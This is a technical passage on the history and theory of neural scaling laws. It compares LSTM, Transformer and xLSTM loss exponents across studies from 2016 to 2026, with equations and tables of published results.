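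It is much harder to say who first believed the scaling hypothesis. People can hold a belief for years without publishing it, and the surviving documents from 2016 and 2017 mostly discuss compute, self-play or particular tasks. None of the papers and emails described here states that scaling up language models would lead to general ability.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests that the matter was still far from settled in 2020. Many people had expected such a large increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns, and Gwern wrote that most of them, "including myself", were surprised when it didn't.

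## Whether the trend belongs to the data or to the architecture

GPT-3, which surprised many people in 2020, was a Transformer, not a recurrent network. Researchers could have used the results of 2016 and 2017 to forecast its gains only if, as Baidu's paper claims, a better architecture lowers the error curve without making it steeper. In that case the curve's exponent depends on the data rather than the architecture, and a curve measured with LSTMs also shows how fast other architectures will improve.

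### What a different exponent would change

Suppose that an old architecture has a loss of $a_1C^{-b_1}$ when trained with compute C, and a new one has a loss of $a_2C^{-b_2}$. To match the new architecture, the old one needs more compute, C′, and the ratio is

$$\frac{C'}{C}=\left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/b_1}C^{\,b_2/b_1-1}$$

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the new architecture has the same advantage at every scale. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a 5% lower loss is always equivalent to 2.8 times the compute. If the new architecture has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with scale.

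Hestness and colleagues stated firmly in their introduction that better architectures do not change the exponent, but later wrote only that they "might not" improve it. Their best evidence came from speech recognition, where two systems with very different designs had the same exponent, −0.299, to within 1%. However, both systems were built around LSTM layers, and the word models were all recurrent too. In their 2019 follow-up, they included the claim in their notation by defining the coefficient as dependent on architecture and the exponent as the difficulty of learning more from each new example. They had not tested a change as large as replacing recurrence with attention.

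### Transformers on the One Billion Word Benchmark

At each position, a Transformer's attention layers score how relevant every earlier position is and take a weighted average of their vectors, rather than updating a state word by word. A word 500 positions back is therefore as directly accessible as the previous one, but the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

In *Mesh-TensorFlow*, Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) described software for splitting one large network across many processors. They used it to train Transformers with up to 4.9 billion parameters on the One Billion Word Benchmark, for ten passes each, and on more than 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The number of attention heads and the width of the feed-forward layers both double from each row of the table to the next.

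| Parameters (billions) | Perplexity per word, benchmark | Fall in loss (nats) | Perplexity per token, Wikipedia | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 35.0 | | 8.74 | |
| 0.22 | 31.7 | 0.099 | 8.03 | 0.085 |
| 0.37 | 28.9 | 0.092 | 7.44 | 0.076 |
| 0.67 | 26.8 | 0.075 | 6.99 | 0.062 |
| 1.28 | 25.1 | 0.066 | 6.55 | 0.065 |
| 2.48 | 24.1 | 0.041 | 6.24 | 0.048 |
| 4.90 | 24.0 | 0.004 | 6.01 | 0.038 |

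The differences between rows imply that about 0.06 billion parameters stay fixed as the model grows, presumably mostly in the word tables. The second-smallest Transformer therefore has about 0.15 billion parameters outside its word tables, as many as Google's largest LSTM. After ten passes over the training data, the Transformer had a perplexity of 31.7 and the LSTM 34.7, a difference of 0.09 nats. The LSTM reached 30.6 after much longer training.

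The Transformer was better at this size, but it did not improve faster with size. On logarithmic axes, its loss had a slope of −0.035 against the number of parameters outside the word tables, measured from the smallest model to the one with 1.28 billion parameters. The slope for Google's LSTMs was −0.037. Extending the LSTM line to 1.2 billion such parameters gives a predicted perplexity of about 24, and the Transformer scored 25.1. The comparison is inexact because the LSTMs had trained for longer, but on this benchmark the recurrent results would have been a good guide to the Transformer's gains.

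The gains then nearly stopped, probably because of the data. The last doubling lowered the loss by only 0.004 nats. Shazeer and colleagues lowered the largest model's perplexity from 24.0 to 23.5 by making its predictions less confident, which they took as a likely sign of overfitting. On Wikipedia, with several times as much text, the same doubling lowered the loss by 0.038 nats. Similarly, English-to-French translation kept improving up to 2.9 billion parameters, while English-to-German, with less training data, peaked at around a billion and then got worse.

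### Scaling laws for Transformers

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended Baidu's kind of measurement to Transformers. At OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages. They found three power laws, each of which holds when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck:

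$$L\propto N^{-0.076},\qquad L\propto D^{-0.095},\qquad L\propto C^{-0.050}$$

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling the number of training tokens lowers it by 6%. Doubling the compute lowers it by 3.4% when the compute is spent on a model of the best size.

Unlike Baidu, Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss directly against model size and compute. They also fitted a single formula for any combination of model size and data:

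$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for parameters and data, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the second term disappears, leaving the power law in N, and with unlimited parameters, the first disappears, leaving the power law in D. Researchers can therefore use the formula to forecast the loss of a model of a given size on a given amount of text, which they could not do with Baidu's curves.

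"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also explained why word embeddings had confused earlier comparisons. Models with different numbers of layers seemed to follow different curves when their embedding parameters were counted, but nearly all of them followed the same curve when those parameters were left out.

Baidu's claim held up well among Transformers. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss hardly changed. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

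Their exponent for data, 0.095, is larger than Baidu's 0.066 for words, but this does not show that Transformers learn faster from data, because the text and the units of text were different too. The effect of the text is easier to see in the slopes against model size:

| Networks | Text | Slope of loss against parameters outside the word tables |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTMs, 2016 | Shuffled news sentences | −0.037 |
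| Transformers, 2018 | Shuffled news sentences | −0.035 |
| The same Transformers | Wikipedia | −0.051 |
| Transformers of Kaplan and colleagues | Web pages | −0.076 |

The first three slopes are calculated from published scores, and the second and third use the models with up to 1.28 billion parameters. In these numbers, the slope depends more on the text than on the architecture. LSTMs and Transformers have nearly the same slope on the same text, while the same Transformers have a noticeably steeper slope on Wikipedia. However, the amount of text and training also varied, and shuffled sentences probably have a higher irreducible error, which flattens the line.

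### Where in the text LSTMs fall behind

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same web pages, with the same 1,024-token context, and compared the loss at different positions in the context. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as Transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

The One Billion Word Benchmark was unlikely to reveal this weakness because its sentences are short. Its test sentences average about 26 words, or roughly 36 tokens at the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues report for their own text. That fits within the first 4% of their context, where LSTMs did as well as Transformers. Shazeer and colleagues joined several sentences into 256-token sequences for training, but the earlier sentences were little help because the benchmark's sentences are shuffled.

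On connected text, distant words become more useful as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law with position in the context, and that it falls faster for larger models. An architecture that cannot use distant text would miss more of this gain as it grew. Baidu's claim could therefore hold on shuffled sentences but fail on whole documents.

### The correction of 2022

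Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional compute on larger models. They estimated that with 100 times the compute, the model should be 29 times as large but trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model and data should grow about equally, so each should grow tenfold for the same increase in compute. Researchers call this the Chinchilla result, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

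Later work traced the disagreement mainly to the 2020 study's small models, its exclusion of embedding parameters, and its use of the same learning-rate warm-up period for every model. Baidu's curves were closer to the later answer. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, they imply that a hundred times the compute should go to a model about 7 times as large, trained on about 15 times as much text. This agreement is partly luck, because Baidu had looked for the best model for each dataset rather than for each compute budget.

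The correction changed how to divide compute between parameters and text. It did not show whether recurrent networks and Transformers have different exponents.

### An advantage that grows with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this question. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text. They subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats per token, then fitted a power law in compute to each architecture's best results.

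| Architecture | Exponent for compute | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM's 0.067 happens to be close to Baidu's 0.066, but the two numbers measure different things. Baidu's describes how error falls as data grows, with no irreducible loss subtracted.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it. That multiple grew by a factor of 3.7, close to the 3.6 predicted by the fitted exponents. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

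Gundlach and colleagues also put the gap at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. This is larger than either measured gap because leading models in 2017 used much more compute than these experiments. The paper gives the compute of notable models in 2023 as $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, which had grown 4.1-fold a year, implying about $2.7\times10^{18}$ in 2017. On the fitted curves, a 2017-style Transformer trained with that much compute would match an LSTM trained with almost 90 times as much. That is consistent with 77, given how coarsely the table rounds the exponents. The paper also cites two earlier estimates of similar size, 60 times and 20 to 50 times.

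However, the figure of 77 is a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about $10^{17}$ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The LSTM in the 2017 comparison would need roughly 2,000 times as many. Even the 29-fold gap may involve some extrapolation, since the LSTM reaches that loss on the fitted curve only at about $8\times10^{17}$ operations.

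Small errors in the exponents also matter a lot at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that by 2023, all the advances they considered had together made training 3,360 times more efficient than training an LSTM. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, changes this estimate to 485 or 35,860.

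The setup may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. With a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the largest LSTM has about 19.3 million parameters in its word table and only 1.2 million in its recurrent layer, half as many as in the recurrent layer of the smallest network in Google's 2016 series. The largest Transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its word table. As the models grew, a larger share of the Transformers' compute could therefore go to processing context, while nearly all of the LSTMs' compute still went to scoring the vocabulary. Google had dealt with this problem in 2016 by adding a projection layer, which the parameter counts show these LSTMs did not have.

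During training, error signals also passed back through only 32 tokens in the LSTMs, but through the full 128-token context in the Transformers. The shorter span limits how well an LSTM can learn connections over longer distances.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, testing eight values at each of eleven widths. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and improved more slowly. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. The experiments are good evidence that a plain LSTM scales worse than a Transformer, but weaker evidence of how much worse.

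Changes within the Transformer family mattered much less. Restoring the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of early Transformers lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Replacing the Adam optimizer with ordinary gradient descent had little effect on the slope, much as Baidu had found for its character models. Baidu's claim therefore held for most improvements but seems to have failed for the largest.

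Its advice to compare architectures on small datasets is risky in that case. A small experiment could have shown that Transformers were better than LSTMs, but it would have greatly understated their advantage at scale.

Gundlach and colleagues took their efficiency estimate for sparse Transformers, which use mixtures of experts, from the literature rather than from experiments. They assumed that these models are twice as efficient as dense Transformers at any scale. On that assumption, steadily larger sparse Transformers appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with dense Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues note that newer recipes, which increase the number of experts as the model grows, might give an advantage that depends on scale.

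### A redesigned recurrent network

In October 2025, a different kind of recurrent network did much better. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM whose developers include Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. The version they tested replaces the memory vector with a matrix:

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,v_tk_t^{\top}$$

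Here $C_t$ is the memory, not compute. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ play the same roles as in the old LSTM. The network adds a content vector $v_t$ to the memory under a key $k_t$ and later retrieves it by multiplying the memory by a similar key. A 512-by-512 memory holds 262,144 numbers, whereas an LSTM with 512 cells holds 512. The gates no longer depend on the previous state, so training can process many positions at once.

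Beck and colleagues trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. Their largest runs used nearly a million times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM. At every compute budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer.

The exponents for compute were nearly the same for the two architectures. With 22 training tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio for Transformers, the exponent was 0.050 for Transformers and 0.047 for xLSTMs. With 110 tokens per parameter, it was 0.047 and 0.046. These exponents are smaller than those of Gundlach and colleagues partly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss. If the larger of the two differences is real, the compute an xLSTM needs to reach the same loss as a Transformer, relative to what the Transformer needs, would grow by a factor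 of about 1.16 with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4 for the old LSTM.

Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of the best model at each compute budget against its size, and xLSTMs and Transformers fell close to a single line. The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute to process context, which allows a larger model on the same budget. This advantage grew as they lengthened the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, because attention takes up a larger share of a Transformer's compute at longer contexts.

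Three of the five authors work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. The paper compares the xLSTM with a standard Transformer design from 2023, not with newer ones that use more efficient forms of attention. It also measures only the loss. A fixed-size memory might still do worse at particular tasks, such as repeating an exact phrase from much earlier in the text, without raising the average loss much.

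These results don't conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the two teams tested different recurrent networks at very different scales. Together they suggest that the limit lay in the old LSTM rather than in carrying a fixed-size state from word to word. It is less clear which part of the old design was responsible, because the xLSTM has a larger memory, has many layers with feed-forward layers between them, and drops the old LSTM's feedback from the previous state to the gates. Neither team trained a deep, well-tuned version of the old LSTM with billions of parameters, so nobody knows how much of the gap such a network would close.

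### Where exponents come from

One family of theories traces the exponent to the data. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a learner that simply memorises what it has seen. Suppose that the frequency of the item with rank r is proportional to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After m examples, the learner has seen most items with a frequency above 1/m, which are those up to a rank of about $m^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. Its error is the total frequency of the rest:

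$$\text{error}\propto\left(m^{1/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{-\alpha}=m^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

An exponent of 0.066, like Baidu's, requires an α of about 0.07, meaning frequency falls as $r^{-1.07}$. This is close to Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r. The match is suggestive, but the paper calls its model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", and it is unclear whether the formula applies beyond that model.

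Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) showed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. They trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next node in random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections, in which most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. Each step of a walk goes to a random neighbour, and nothing in this task follows a power law. The Transformer's loss still fell towards its floor as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves did.

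Even a simple learner that estimates the walker's probabilities by counting produces a power law. As in Baidu's coin-toss example, its errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{D}$. The excess loss grows with the square of the errors, so it falls as $1/D$. A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore weak evidence of anything special about language.

The slope of the line still depends on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained Transformers on real text, on text generated by smaller and smaller language models, and on text from a model that looks at only one previous token. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The exponents for the random graph are many times larger than Baidu's. Theories based on word frequencies or distant connections in text may therefore still be needed to explain why language models improve so slowly.

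Some of that slowness comes from how researchers fit the curves. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Hoffmann and colleagues included an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats and found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, compared with 0.076 and 0.095 in the 2020 study, which left it out. Baidu's language fits also left it out, so their exponents may be too small for the same reason.

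Researchers still disagree about whether better architectures can change the exponent. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models. In their account, loss falls in inverse proportion to a network's width because the network packs many features into the same dimensions. They think loss also falls in inverse proportion to depth because the layers act like an ensemble whose errors average out. They expect most changes to data and architecture to affect only the coefficients, much as Baidu had claimed, but leave open the possibility that a different kind of model could have better exponents.

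Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that the exponent can change even among Transformers. It improved most with model growth, in which the network gets larger during training. A 7.4-billion-parameter model grown this way matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a collection of language tasks, with about a twentieth of the compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so that comparison alone could reflect a better coefficient. The reduction in compute also grew with scale, however, which is stronger evidence of a better exponent. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger reductions to making more of the network's depth usable. If they are right, Baidu's rule can fail even for a smaller change than the one from LSTMs to Transformers, and researchers need to test a new design at several sizes to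 tell how much it will help a large model.
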